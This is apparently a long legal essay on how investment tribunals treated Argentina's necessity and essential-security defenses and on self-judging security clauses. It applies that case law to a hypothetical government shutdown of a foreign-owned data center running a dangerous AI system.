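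If the CMS tribunal had kept its view of the facts but read Article XI as the LG&E tribunal did, Argentina could have won, at least for the worst months. Argentina would not have needed to show that its measures were the only way to respond, and its earlier policy mistakes would not have barred the defense. The CMS tribunal had accepted that the government was right to act to prevent a collapse. It might still have considered the crisis too mild to involve essential security, but Argentina could then have relied on public order.

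Legal method therefore explains more of the split than the burden of proof does, and probably more than the assessment of the facts, but it does not explain everything. In *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, Reinisch (2006) notes that the LG&E tribunal dealt with necessity under both general international law and the treaty clause. Its favorable view of Argentina's case under Article 25 put it in direct conflict with CMS on customary law too. To reach that view, it had to treat the crisis as more serious than CMS had and read "only way" more loosely.

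Rezek and van den Berg each joined one tribunal that accepted the defense and another that rejected it, so the arbitrators' identities offer no simple explanation for the disagreement either. Because tribunals deliberate in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the two men changed their minds, gave way to their colleagues or found the evidence stronger in one case.

However, Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals that rejected the defense, and the Enron and Sempra awards share much of their reasoning. The Sempra tribunal said it had examined the matter anew, but two of its members had also decided CMS. An operator therefore should not present the three awards as three independent opinions against one. Earlier awards do not bind later tribunals, and whether the host state could rely on a clause like Article XI might depend heavily on who presided.

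## How did Continental Casualty and the annulment committees change the law?

Three of the first four tribunals rejected Argentina's defense, but its prospects improved between 2007 and 2011. The tribunal in Continental Casualty v. Argentina accepted the defense for most of the crisis measures, and committees annulled the Enron and Sempra awards. These decisions made it easier for a state to rely on a clause like Article XI of the US–Argentina BIT without also meeting the conditions of customary necessity. They did much less to settle what makes a measure "necessary".

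### Exception or excuse?

An essential security clause can work as an exception, so that a measure it covers does not breach the treaty, whereas customary necessity excuses a breach that has already occurred.

The committee that reviewed the CMS award drew this distinction in September 2007. It called Article XI "a threshold requirement" and Article 25 "an excuse". ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Partial Annulment of Continental Casualty Company* (2011) reproduces the passage in full. The committee's opinion was influential partly because James Crawford, one of the three members, had been the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility. But in Mitchell v. Congo (2006), another committee had treated an identical clause in an American treaty with the Congo as an excuse.

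The choice affects almost everything the two sides have to argue about.

| | Security clause as an exception | Customary necessity as an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Those in the clause, such as a measure "necessary" for public order or essential security | All those in Article 25, including a grave and imminent peril and "the only way" |
| State's contribution to the emergency | No automatic bar, but it may show that the state could have avoided the measure | A substantial contribution defeats the plea |
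| Burden of proof | The state must show that the clause covers its measure, but the investor may need to suggest alternatives | The state must prove the main conditions; who must prove contribution is disputed |
| Duration | The measure must be necessary when the state takes it; tribunals differ on what happens afterwards | The excuse lasts only as long as the emergency |

### Why the CMS award survived

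*ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions* (Kurtz, 2007) shows how the CMS tribunal used the strict conditions of Article 25 to narrow Article XI. The annulment committee called this reading a "manifest error of law". It thought the tribunal should at least have decided how the treaty clause and the customary rule were related. But an error of law is not a ground for annulment. The committee found that the tribunal had applied Article XI, although "cryptically and defectively", and so had not manifestly exceeded its powers, and CMS kept its award of US$133.2 million.

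The committee described two ways the treaty clause and customary necessity might fit together. Both might bear on whether the state acted wrongfully at all, in which case the treaty clause would prevail as the more specific rule. Alternatively, customary necessity might become relevant only after a tribunal had found a breach.

Kurtz explains that this choice affects which test a tribunal applies. If both rules address the same question, custom can still fill gaps in the treaty, and a tribunal might keep the "only way" test because the treaty does not define "necessary". The International Court of Justice similarly used the customary law of self-defense to apply a security clause in the Oil Platforms case (2003). If custom becomes relevant only after a breach, tribunals have more freedom to develop a separate test for the clause, as the Continental tribunal did in 2008.

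### Continental Casualty

Continental Casualty, an American insurer, owned almost all of CNA ART, which sold workers' compensation insurance in Argentina. Local rules required CNA ART to keep nearly all its capital in the country. In 2001 it tried to protect itself against a devaluation by moving into dollar assets, including bank deposits, treasury bills and government loans. It held about US$101 million in these assets when the crisis measures began. Continental put its loss at US$46.4 million.

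None of the three arbitrators had sat on the first four tribunals. The president, Giorgio Sacerdoti, was also a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

In the award published by ICSID, the tribunal considered Article XI first because a successful defense under the treaty might make it unnecessary to examine necessity under customary law. It agreed with the CMS committee that the two defenses were different. Customary law imposes strict conditions because a state can plead necessity against almost any international obligation. Article XI limits only the promises in one treaty, and the two governments that made them also agreed to the limit. The tribunal therefore saw no reason to assume that the same conditions applied to Article XI.

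Continental argued that "essential security" meant safety from external threats and that "public order" meant a society's basic policies and morals. The tribunal thought both definitions far too narrow. It read public order as public peace, which riots can threaten whatever their cause, and it accepted that a severe economic crisis could affect essential security. It also rejected the CMS tribunal's requirement that a state be close to collapse, because there was "no point in having such protection if there is nothing left to protect".

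#### A test from trade law

The tribunal still had to decide what "necessary" meant, so it turned to Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). That article allows states to depart from trade rules when necessary for purposes such as protecting health or public morals. The tribunal reasoned that Article XI came from older American commercial treaties, which reflected the wording of Article XX.

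In trade law, a measure can be necessary without being indispensable, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. Adjudicators weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts commerce. They then ask whether the state had a reasonably available alternative that would have complied with the treaty, or at least departed from it less.

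The test differs most from customary necessity in this last step. Under custom, even a costly lawful alternative defeats the plea. In trade law, an alternative does not count if it is merely theoretical, or if it would impose prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. It must also provide the level of protection the state has chosen. Searching every server by hand while a dangerous AI system kept running would be a poor alternative under this test.

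#### Which measures passed

The tribunal examined the measures one at a time.

| Measure | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on bank withdrawals, December 2001 | Passed | Depositors were draining the banks, and further negotiations with lenders and the provinces could not replace urgent action |
| Devaluation of the peso | Passed | Voluntary debt exchanges had already failed, and Argentina could not have adopted the dollar alone |
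| Conversion of dollar deposits and contracts into pesos | Passed | It spread the burden of the devaluation, which would otherwise have fallen very unevenly |
| Default on government debt and the new terms imposed on deposits and government loans | Passed | Public money was short, and the government eased the terms for depositors as the economy recovered |
| Exchange offer for treasury bills, December 2004 | Failed | The economy was returning to normal, the offer was low, and holders had to give up their other rights |

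The option of adopting the US dollar shows how much the test could matter. The CMS tribunal had counted it among Argentina's alternatives. In Continental, the economist Sebastian Edwards, who had also given evidence for Sempra, supported the same idea but conceded that it would have required massive help from the US government. The Continental tribunal found that no such help was available. Argentina also produced Edwards's May 2001 article, "The false promise of dollarization". The tribunal dismissed the option as purely theoretical.

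Argentina's necessity defense failed for the treasury bills largely because of timing. Argentina offered to exchange the bills for securities worth only about 30 cents on the dollar, three months after it had filed to return to the international debt market. Anyone who accepted had to waive all other rights, including the protection of the BIT. Argentina had defended a similar waiver in 2002 by pointing to local courts, which were often ignoring the emergency laws and might have let creditors recover twice. The tribunal found that this risk no longer existed by 2004, because Argentina's Supreme Court had upheld those laws.

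Continental recovered US$2.8 million plus interest, according to IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011), or about 6 percent of what it had claimed.

#### Argentina's own part in the crisis

The rule in Article 25 on contribution did not apply to Article XI, but the tribunal still asked whether Argentina could have avoided the crisis. It did so because a state's emergency measures might not be "necessary" if the state had earlier endangered its own security when it could have followed another policy.

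The Continental Casualty tribunal found that Argentina had made serious efforts in 2000 and 2001 to prevent the crisis, including a law requiring a balanced budget. The International Monetary Fund had praised and financed the fixed exchange rate, and experts still disagreed about what would have worked. Abandoning the fixed rate earlier would probably have forced a default anyway. The tribunal accepted that different policies years before might have prevented the crisis, but Argentina would have had to adopt them against outside advice.

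The CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals had treated a decade of policy mistakes as a substantial contribution to the crisis. Under the Continental approach, a host state that had licensed an AI system in line with widely accepted safety advice could probably still rely on the clause if the advice proved wrong, but a state that had ignored a specific warning would find it much harder to do so.

### Was trade law the right place to look?

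The tribunal's historical argument is fairly weak because Article XX of GATT does not mention essential security, which has its own exception in Article XXI. Enron's dispute depended on the same clause, and its lawyers later told an annulment committee that the Continental tribunal's analysis was even more flawed than Argentina's.

Another objection is practical. A government that loses a trade dispute normally has to change its measure for the future, whereas a finding of necessity under Article XI leaves a private investor with losses it has already suffered. Continental argued that because the treaty was meant to provide a stable framework for investment, the threshold should be high and "necessary" should mean indispensable.

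The tribunal had reason to borrow from trade law, because it had to find a meaning for "necessary" somewhere and trade adjudicators had the most experience applying the word. Continental had itself cited cases on GATT Article XX. Argentina did not pass the test on everything, and the tribunal held it liable over the treasury bills. Trade law is easier to defend as a workable method than as evidence of what the two governments intended in 1991.

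The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Continental later complained that the tribunal had accepted Argentina's measures once there was some evidence casting doubt on the alternatives. Argentina replied that it had first proved that Article XI applied, and that the tribunal had discussed Continental's alternatives only because Argentina denied having any. Whoever was right, an operator would be unwise to rely on the state's formal burden of proof. It would need to describe another practical way the government could have stopped the AI system at the time.

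### Sempra: the wrong law

The Sempra tribunal issued its award on 28 September 2007, three days after the CMS committee criticized the approach the tribunal followed. A different committee addressed that approach in June 2010, in ICSID's *Decision on the Argentine Republic’s Application for Annulment of the Award*.

The committee compared Article XI with Article 25 and concluded that they shared some words but dealt with different situations. Article 25 applies to conduct that is already wrongful, whereas measures within Article XI are not wrongful. Custom might help to explain a word in the treaty, but the customary conditions were not mandatory, and two states were free to agree on a broader defense.

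The committee concluded that the tribunal, by refusing to review Article XI separately, had not applied the treaty clause at all and had let a customary rule override the law that the two states had chosen. The committee thought this was obvious from a simple reading of the award, so it found the excess of powers "manifest" and annulled the whole award.

This result is hard to reconcile with CMS. Both tribunals had used customary conditions to decide a defense under Article XI. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* explains that the CMS committee regarded the tribunal as having applied the treaty, though defectively. The Sempra tribunal had been more explicit about skipping a separate review, which gives the Sempra committee some basis for treating that award differently. But the tribunal had also explained why it thought the treaty clause depended on custom.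 That explanation could easily count as a mistaken interpretation, which committees have no power to correct.

### Enron: what does "only way" mean?

A month later, another committee annulled the Enron tribunal's findings against Argentina for a different reason. According to ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), the problem was how the tribunal had applied Article 25. The committee saw no ground for annulment in the tribunal's view that Article XI and Article 25 had the same or similar conditions, and it left tribunals to decide whether that view was right.

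The tribunal had reasoned that there are always many ways to deal with an economic crisis. The committee traced the alternatives to a report by Edwards, who was also Enron's expert. The only alternative he had identified for January 2002, when Argentina passed its emergency law, was to devalue the peso without converting dollar contracts, while helping the debtors who could not pay. The tribunal apparently accepted that other options had existed and immediately concluded that Argentina's measures were not "the only way".

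The committee objected that Edwards was an economist and had not tried to interpret Article 25. The tribunal had to decide what the legal test was before using his evidence, and the committee identified several possible tests.

| Open question | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| What counts as another way? | Any other possible measure, or only one that would involve no breach of international law or a less serious breach |
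| Does it have to work as well? | A less effective measure might defeat the plea, or the state might be entitled to choose the one much more likely to succeed |
| Who judges, and with what information? | The tribunal with hindsight, a reasonable and qualified decision-maker at the time, or the state itself within a margin of appreciation |

The literal reading would cause problems in an AI emergency as well as in an economic crisis. Suppose the host state could stop the system by cutting the data center's power, seizing the site or destroying the servers, and each would breach the treaty. Under the literal reading, a necessity plea would fail for any of the three because the other two were available. If only less serious breaches count as alternatives, the state could still plead necessity for the least serious measure, but not for destroying the servers if cutting the power would have been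 enough.

The committee illustrated the question of effectiveness with an example in which one measure breaches the treaty but has a 90 percent chance of being 90 percent effective, while a lawful one has a 50 percent chance of being 60 percent effective. If failure means no protection, the expected protection is 81 percent for the unlawful measure and 30 percent for the lawful one. The committee did not say whether the state may choose the unlawful measure. A tribunal that took the literal reading would have to reject the unlawful measure, even if the lawful one would probably leave most of the danger in place.

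#### What counts as a contribution?

The Enron tribunal had made the same leap when it found Argentina's contribution to the crisis substantial. An economist may call a policy misguided without showing that the state contributed to the emergency in the legal sense. The committee pointed out that, read literally, Article 25 would deny the necessity defense to any state whose conduct had played even a small and unforeseeable part in the emergency. The tribunal seemed to require some kind of fault, because it described the rule as preventing a party from profiting from its own fault, but it had not explained whether the state must have acted deliberately, recklessly or only negligently.

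The committee annulled the findings on both "only way" and contribution. It also annulled the tribunal's rejection of Article XI, which rested on the same findings. Finally, it annulled the findings that Argentina had breached its promises of fair and equitable treatment and the umbrella clause, because a valid defense might have meant that there was no breach. The annulment did not establish that Argentina's defense was valid.

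### Did the committees go too far?

The CMS and Enron committees left the interpretation of Article XI to tribunals, while the Sempra committee annulled an award because of how the tribunal had handled that article. Investors could fairly complain that the survival of similar awards depended on who reviewed them.

Another objection to the Enron decision is that the committee faulted the tribunal for not answering questions that, as the committee acknowledged, the parties did not appear to have argued. Enron therefore lost an award it had won on the arguments presented. Friedland and Brumpton accuse annulment committees of a "manifest abuse" of the excess-of-powers ground.

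The committee answered that a tribunal must apply the law even if the parties explain it badly. This principle is reasonable, and the tribunal had given brief reasoning on a very large claim. However, the committee accepted that a tribunal may decide such questions without saying so. The Enron tribunal might have taken "only way" literally, which the committee had said it was free to do. The criticism of the award is therefore more convincing than the decision to annul it.

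Annulment was unlikely to produce a single rule. In *Annulment Faute de Mieux*, Alain Pellet considers it of little help against inconsistent awards. He quotes the committee in M.C.I. v. Ecuador, which held that tribunals are primarily responsible for consistency.

### Does the exception end with the emergency?

Both sides applied for partial annulment of the Continental award, and a committee rejected both applications in September 2011. Two of its members, Gavan Griffith and Christer Söderlund, had presided over the Enron and Sempra committees.

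Continental complained mainly about duration. It had argued that Argentina should at least compensate it once the economy recovered, and the tribunal had not answered this directly. Under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that pleads customary necessity must resume complying with its obligations when the emergency ends. The LG&E tribunal had applied the same idea to Article XI.

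The annulment committee in Continental thought the tribunal had implicitly answered the question of compensation. If Article XI covered a measure, the treaty did not apply to that measure, so there was no breach for which Argentina could later owe compensation. This was true even though Continental still felt the effects after the crisis had passed.

Argentina complained that the decision on the treasury bills was illogical because Article XI protected it when it stopped paying them in 2002, and its 2004 offer gave the holders something instead of nothing. The committee replied that the default had not extinguished all of the holders' rights, but the 2004 decree effectively had, at a time when this was no longer necessary.

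That reasoning could divide the claim over the data center in two. The destruction of the servers is complete on day 0, so if the clause covered it, the operator could not recover the servers' value later because the danger had passed. The power cut continues, because officials have to maintain it and could end it on any day. Argentina's own lawyers had distinguished the conversion of debts into pesos, which took effect at once, from a continuing act such as the detention of a hostage. No known award applies this distinction to a closed business, but an operator could argue that the host state needed a fresh justification for each day after day 30.

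### Did the split close?

According to *Revisiting the Necessity Defense* (2012), five cases under the US–Argentina BIT had produced divergent readings of Article XI and the customary-law necessity defense, which the annulment committees had not resolved. Later awards against Argentina mostly rejected the defense.

| Award | Treaty partner | Clause like Article XI? | Was the necessity defense successful? |
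|---|---|---|---|
| Total (liability decision, 2010) | France | No | No |
| Impregilo (2011) | Italy | No | No |
| El Paso (2011) | United States | Yes | No |
| EDF (2012) | France | No | No |
| Urbaser (2016) | Spain | No | Yes, for the emergency measures |

Sacerdoti presided over both Continental and Total. Argentina won most of Continental, where it could rely on Article XI, but lost its necessity plea in Total, where it had only customary law. This supports the view that the clause matters, although Total's complaints about energy prices also concerned different measures, some of which lasted for years.

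El Paso shows the risk of relying too heavily on the clause. The tribunal treated Article XI as a rule separate from customary law, but a majority held that a state could not invoke it after contributing substantially to its own emergency. Article XI does not contain this condition, so the majority drew it from general principles of law. Argentina therefore lost for much the same reason as in CMS, even though the El Paso tribunal better explained how the treaty and custom fit together.

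In Urbaser, a dispute over a water concession near Buenos Aires, the tribunal accepted Argentina's defense of necessity under customary international law for its emergency measures. It found that Argentina had treated the investors unfairly when it later renegotiated the concession, but awarded them no damages. A host state whose treaty has no security clause would rely heavily on that award, because the tribunals in Total, Impregilo and EDF had rejected the same defense.

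## Who decides whether a security measure was necessary?

The tribunals in the Argentine cases disagreed about what "necessary" meant in Article XI, but they all treated the decision as theirs to make. Many newer treaties are written to leave that decision to the state, usually by protecting measures that "it considers necessary". Such a self-judging clause would make the host state's defense much easier after an AI emergency, but it would not automatically end the operator's case, because tribunals have still checked whether the state relied on the clause in good faith.

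### Five kinds of treaty

| Type of treaty | Example | Who decides whether the measure was necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| No security clause | Argentina–France BIT | The tribunal, under customary law |
| Security clause without self-judging words | US–Argentina BIT: "measures necessary for" public order or essential security | The tribunal |
| Self-judging clause | US model BIT of 2012: "measures that it considers necessary" | The state, if it acts in good faith |
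| Self-judging clause with a closed list | CETA: measures "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The state, but the tribunal decides whether the situation is on the list |
| Clause that removes the matter from arbitration | India's model BIT of 2015: security decisions are "non-justiciable" | The state, if the clause works as written |

A host state whose treaty has no security clause has to fall back on its police powers or on customary necessity.

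Some treaties do not fit neatly into the table. India's 1998 treaty with Mauritius, which governed the Devas dispute, covers action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests" but does not contain the word "necessary", so the state would seem to have to prove little more than the purpose of its measure. India has since adopted self-judging wording, such as "it considers necessary" in its 2024 treaty with the United Arab Emirates.

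### The argument over Article XI

Article XI does not specify who judges necessity. Argentina argued that the state does, and that a tribunal may review only whether the state acted in good faith. The American international lawyers Anne-Marie Slaughter and William Burke-White supported this reading as Argentina's experts. José Alvarez, who had drafted the American model text on which the treaty was based, opposed this reading as an expert for the investors.

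In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over American support for the Contra rebels and attacks on Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua relied partly on a 1956 commercial treaty, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a state's essential security interests. The court compared this clause with the security exception in GATT, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". Because the 1956 treaty lacked the word "considers", the court itself decided whether the measures were necessary. In 1986 it held that the United States could not justify mining the ports as necessary for its security. It was also not persuaded that the US trade embargo was necessary, although the president had declared a national emergency.

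*Witness Statement of Anne-Marie Slaughter and William Burke-White* argued that this case had made American officials determined to keep control over security decisions. When the Senate approved eight investment treaties in 1988, it recorded its understanding that either state could take "all measures necessary" against extraordinary threats. In 1992 the State Department sent the Senate a model treaty with a clause identical to Article XI. Its commentary called the clause self-judging and said that American negotiators were careful to point this out every time. The US–Bahrain BIT of 1999 put the words "it considers necessary" in the text, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate that they only made an implicit understanding explicit.

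If this was the understanding, it is odd that the negotiators did not write it into Article XI. Slaughter and Burke-White called the wording "strategic ambiguity", a compromise between officials who wanted strong protection for American investors and others who wanted freedom to act on security. Slaughter and Burke-White accepted that the United States had given its treaty partners the same freedom to act against American companies.

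Alvarez replied in *Opinion of Jose E. Alvarez* that the United States knew how to write a self-judging clause when it wanted one. The International Court of Justice had explained the difference between self-judging clauses and other clauses five years before the Argentine treaty. In June 1992, seven months after signing that treaty, the United States signed a treaty with Russia that had an identical security clause and a protocol stating that essential security was self-judging. The Argentine treaty's protocol explained another part of Article XI but did not mention self-judgment.

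Alvarez also noticed that all of his opponents' evidence concerned essential security, and none of it showed that the United States had ever considered "public order" self-judging. This would matter in an AI emergency because a government could rely on the public order part of Article XI if the AI system had caused riots or shut down emergency services.

Slaughter and Alvarez had each done earlier work that was in some tension with their side's position. Slaughter had worked on Nicaragua's legal team in the case in which the court rejected self-judgment. Alvarez had written in 1989 that the standard American text did not settle whether security exceptions were subject to dispute settlement, and that arbitrators would be free to reject the court's precedent.

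Alvarez's argument is still stronger. The State Department's 1992 commentary came after the two governments signed the treaty. Kenneth Vandevelde, another former American negotiator, found no public record that the United States had told any treaty partner its clause was self-judging. Argentina did agree with the self-judging reading, but by then investors were suing it.

Every tribunal that ruled on the point held that Article XI was reviewable. The CMS tribunal expected states that want to decide for themselves to reserve that power expressly. The ICSID tribunal in LG&E based its answer on the two governments' understanding in November 1991, and said the United States began to treat such clauses as self-judging only in 1992.

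The LG&E tribunal added that it hardly mattered whether the clause was self-judging, because even a self-judging clause would require a good-faith review that "does not significantly differ" from its own analysis. That may have been true of its own test, which let Argentina choose among several possible responses, but it is much less true of the stricter test in Continental Casualty. In the data center example, a tribunal applying the stricter test would ask whether the government could have wiped the servers instead of destroying them. A tribunal limited to good faith would ask only whether the government could plausibly have destroyed them to stop the AI system. The outcome of the claim for US$300 million of servers could depend on which test the tribunal applies.

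A host state could therefore rely on a clause like Article XI in an AI emergency, but it would have to persuade the tribunal that each measure was necessary. In Oil Platforms (2003), the United States relied on a similar security clause in its 1955 treaty with Iran to defend its destruction of Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after attacks on shipping in the Gulf. The International Court of Justice closely examined the American attacks under the law of self-defense, described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective", and found that the United States had not met it. Iran still lost its claim because the American attacks had not interfered with the commerce that the treaty protected.

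The case is a fairly close parallel to a foreign military strike on a data center. But the court was applying the rules on armed force, so a tribunal might be less strict with a government that merely cut off the power within its own territory.

### What review survives when the state decides

Wolters Kluwer's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* describes the 2024 award in Seda as the first publicly known one on a self-judging security clause, which allows a state to take measures "it considers necessary". American investors had sued after Colombian prosecutors seized land for a property development near Medellín because of suspected links to drug trafficking. Colombia relied on the security clause in its trade agreement with the United States. Under a footnote to the agreement, if a state invokes the clause in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

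In the ICSID case *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia*, the tribunal agreed that the state decides whether its measures are necessary. It thought the footnote pointed to a particular outcome but did not specify the standard of review. The tribunal chose a "light-touch" review of good faith, asking whether the measure was plausibly connected to the security interest. It found that Colombia met this standard and dismissed the case.

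The investors argued that a valid security defense would only stop the tribunal from ordering Colombia to withdraw its measures, and that Colombia would still have to pay compensation. The tribunal disagreed. Like the CMS annulment committee, it treated the security clause as an exception, so there was no breach to compensate. The same reasoning would be a serious problem for a data center operator whose site is already running again, because it would need compensation more than an order to reopen.

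#### Riverside v. Nicaragua

A second award, in October 2025, was less favorable to the state. Riverside, an American company, owned an avocado farm in Nicaragua. During nationwide unrest in 2018, armed occupiers, including former Contra fighters, took over the farm. In late May of that year, President Daniel Ortega ordered the police to stay in their barracks. Riverside claimed that the state had failed to protect the farm. Nicaragua relied on the self-judging clause in DR-CAFTA, a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic.

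The tribunal accepted that it could not overrule the state's judgment of what was necessary, but it held that good faith imposed two conditions. The state had to invoke the clause in due time, so that investors knew the agreement might not protect them, and its measures had to be reasonably or plausibly related to essential security. Ortega's order met both conditions. The tribunal considered his announcement of it in a televised interview sufficient notice, even though he did not mention the clause.

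The clause protected Nicaragua only while the unrest lasted. Nicaragua lifted the order in late July 2018 and then spent three years negotiating with the occupiers and relocating them. It argued that the clause also covered these efforts, but the tribunal disagreed because Nicaragua itself had described the unrest as over by the end of July. Nicaragua still won the case, as Latinvex's *BakerHostetler Secures Nicaragua Victory* (2025) reports, and Riverside recovered none of the roughly US$689 million in dispute.

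EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* argues that the award tightens the review of self-judging clauses. The clearest example is the timing condition, which is open to criticism because the clause contains no deadline and a government in an emergency has more urgent things to do than notify investors. But a state that first mentions security years later, in its written defense, may well have thought of it only after the investor sued.

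#### A self-judging clause in the data center example

The host state could very probably rely on a self-judging clause to justify cutting the power on day 0. It would have to identify the danger and show that the cut was a plausible response. It could probably defend destroying the servers in the same way, even if its engineers later concluded that wiping them would have been enough. An honest but overcautious government should win under this kind of clause.

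The state would find it harder to defend the shutdown during the ninety days after the danger ended. The operator would cite Riverside and argue that the government's announcement on day 30 ended the clause's protection. The state would need to connect the continued shutdown to a remaining risk, such as hidden copies of the AI system. If inspectors were still searching for copies, a tribunal applying light review might side with the state. If the ministry had just forgotten to sign the reopening order, the state would have no plausible security reason for the delay.

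A government might cut off the data center without explanation because it feared panic or did not want to alert the people operating the AI system. Under Riverside, it would risk losing the clause's protection by giving no notice. A confidential warning to the operator might be enough notice, although no known award has considered one.

The 2012 US model BIT and similar treaties let a state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security. The host state might use this provision to keep its technical assessment from the tribunal while asking the arbitrators to accept that its fears were genuine. Disclosing a summary would be safer, because the state still has to show some connection between the danger and the shutdown.

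An operator might try to avoid the clause by invoking a most-favored-nation promise and pointing to another of the host state's treaties that has no security exception. Riverside tried this with Nicaragua's treaties with Russia and Switzerland. The tribunal rejected the argument because the clause began with "Nothing in this Agreement", so the exception also applied to the most-favored-nation promise.

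American self-judging clauses are narrower than Article XI in one respect, because the United States dropped "public order" from its model treaty in 2004. The host state must therefore present the AI emergency as a matter of essential security, which should not be difficult if the danger is serious. In a trade dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel interpreted essential security interests to include protecting the population from external threats and maintaining law and order at home.

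### When the treaty lists the permitted situations

The same trade dispute is the leading authority on closed lists. From 2016, Russia restricted road and rail shipments crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It relied on the security exception in Article XXI of GATT, which lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security only if the action relates to nuclear material, relates to the arms trade and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia told the panel that invoking the exception was enough to end the case.

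The panel disagreed, and the report from the WTO (2019) divides the decision between the panel and the state.

1. The panel decides objectively whether one of the listed situations exists.
2. The state defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith and in enough detail to show that they are genuine.
3. The panel checks that the measures are not implausible as a way to protect those interests.
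4. The state decides whether the measures are necessary.

The panel found support for this division in the 1947 negotiations. Some members of the American delegation wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself. Others feared that governments would use security as an excuse to escape their obligations, and one delegate would rather have abandoned the project than accept such a loophole. The second group won a vote within the delegation.

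Russia passed the test despite explaining itself poorly. It described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighboring country because it did not want to disclose information. The panel called the explanation "minimally satisfactory" and accepted it because the United Nations General Assembly had already recognized an armed conflict between the two countries. The panel warned that a state must be more specific when the emergency is further from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order.

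The first step would be the hardest for a host state in an AI emergency. The panel's definition of an emergency in international relations included "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state", which might cover a case where an AI system had disrupted a whole country. But in December 2022, a later WTO panel took a narrower view in a dispute over American labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong. It required a situation of the utmost gravity, amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in international relations, and ruled against the United States.

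Under the narrower definition, an accident at one data center would almost certainly not qualify, however dangerous it was to local people. The host state's case would be much stronger if a foreign government controlled the AI system or if the system was attacking other countries. The item on military supplies might help if the data center served the armed forces, since CETA extends that item to services and technology, but it would not cover an ordinary commercial site.

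The operator should check whether a treaty's list of security threats is closed. The security clause in the Energy Charter Treaty introduces war and international emergencies with the word "including", so other threats may qualify, and it has a separate item for public order. A host state could rely on that clause in a purely domestic AI emergency, but the treaty would help an operator only with an energy investment, such as a power plant built to supply the data center.

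These WTO rulings do not bind investment tribunals. The Seda tribunal considered them helpful but inconclusive, because the Colombian clause did not list the circumstances in which it applied. The rulings are influential mainly because the treaties use similar wording, and both the Seda and Riverside tribunals borrowed the idea of plausibility from them.

### When the treaty keeps arbitrators out

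Some states have tried to avoid review altogether. India's 2015 model treaty provides that a tribunal may not review the merits of a security decision, even when it is only assessing compensation. Under a treaty with this wording, the host state would identify the shutdown as a security decision and immediately ask the tribunal to dismiss the operator's case.

The operator would respond that the arbitrators still have to decide whether the government made a security decision at all. Tribunals generally have the power to rule on their own jurisdiction, and a government could otherwise remove any dispute from arbitration by calling it a security matter. This argument might succeed against an obvious pretext, such as a shutdown intended to help a domestic competitor, but it would be weak if officials had documented a real danger. No known award has applied the Indian wording to an AI emergency.

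Other exclusions are much narrower. Article 1138 of NAFTA kept arbitrators from reviewing a government's decision to block or restrict a foreign acquisition for national security reasons. Alvarez thought its purpose was probably to protect the US president's power to stop foreign takeovers. A host state could use such a clause after blocking a foreign company's purchase of a data center, but not after switching off one the company already owned.

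### What states can change before an emergency

States that want a clearer rule for AI emergencies can agree on how to interpret their existing treaties. They could declare that essential security includes containing a dangerous AI system, or that a confidential notice to the operator is sufficient. They could also protect investors by confirming that the state must pay for destroyed equipment.

Whether an agreement between governments on a treaty's meaning binds a tribunal depends on its form. In Seda, the United States supported Colombia's argument that arbitrators could not review the security clause at all. The tribunal considered the two governments' shared position but did not follow it, because the law of treaties does not make such an agreement conclusive and the governments could not use it to amend the text. Under the 2012 US model treaty, however, a formal joint decision on the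 meaning of a provision binds tribunals.

Governments would do best to make such a decision before an emergency. If they made it after the operator had filed its claim, the operator would object that they were changing the rules to defeat the claim. The operator's home state might also be reluctant to sign a declaration that helped another government avoid paying the operator.

#### A carve-out for AI safety

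A more direct solution is to exclude a whole subject from investor claims. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016, did this for tobacco after Philip Morris had sued Australia and Uruguay. It lets a state deny investors arbitration for claims against its tobacco control measures. The agreement that replaced it in 2018, after the United States withdrew, kept the clause. A state that uses this option does not have to prove that its measure was necessary or even useful.

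Governments could write a similar clause for AI safety, but its scope would be harder to define. Tobacco control covers a recognizable group of products, whereas an "AI safety measure" might be an emergency shutdown, a licensing rule, or an order to move data to a domestic provider. A broad definition would remove much of the protection that leads companies to invest in data centers, while a narrow one might not cover the emergency that occurs. The parties could limit the exclusion to temporary orders against an identified danger and let investors challenge anything that continued after, say, sixty days. In the example, the operator could then arbitrate the second half of the shutdown.

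#### Leaving the treaty

A state can also withdraw from a treaty that gives it too little freedom, but the treaty's sunset clause, also called a survival clause, continues to protect existing investments. This protection usually lasts ten more years under American BITs and twenty under the Energy Charter Treaty, so giving notice on day 0 would not help the host state against this operator.

The US Senate considered this problem after the Nicaragua case. Senator Christopher Dodd suggested changing the model treaty to let a state end it early for national security or foreign policy reasons. According to Alvarez, the government rejected the idea because it would have made the right to arbitration worthless to American investors.

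Two states can agree to end a treaty and cancel its sunset clause. Twenty-three European Union countries signed an agreement in 2020 to do this for the BITs between them. A host state would need its treaty partner's consent, and existing investors who had relied on the treaty's protection would probably argue that the two governments could not take it away. The security clause already in force is therefore likely to be the one that applies to a data center built today.

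## How have tribunals treated security measures against technology investors?

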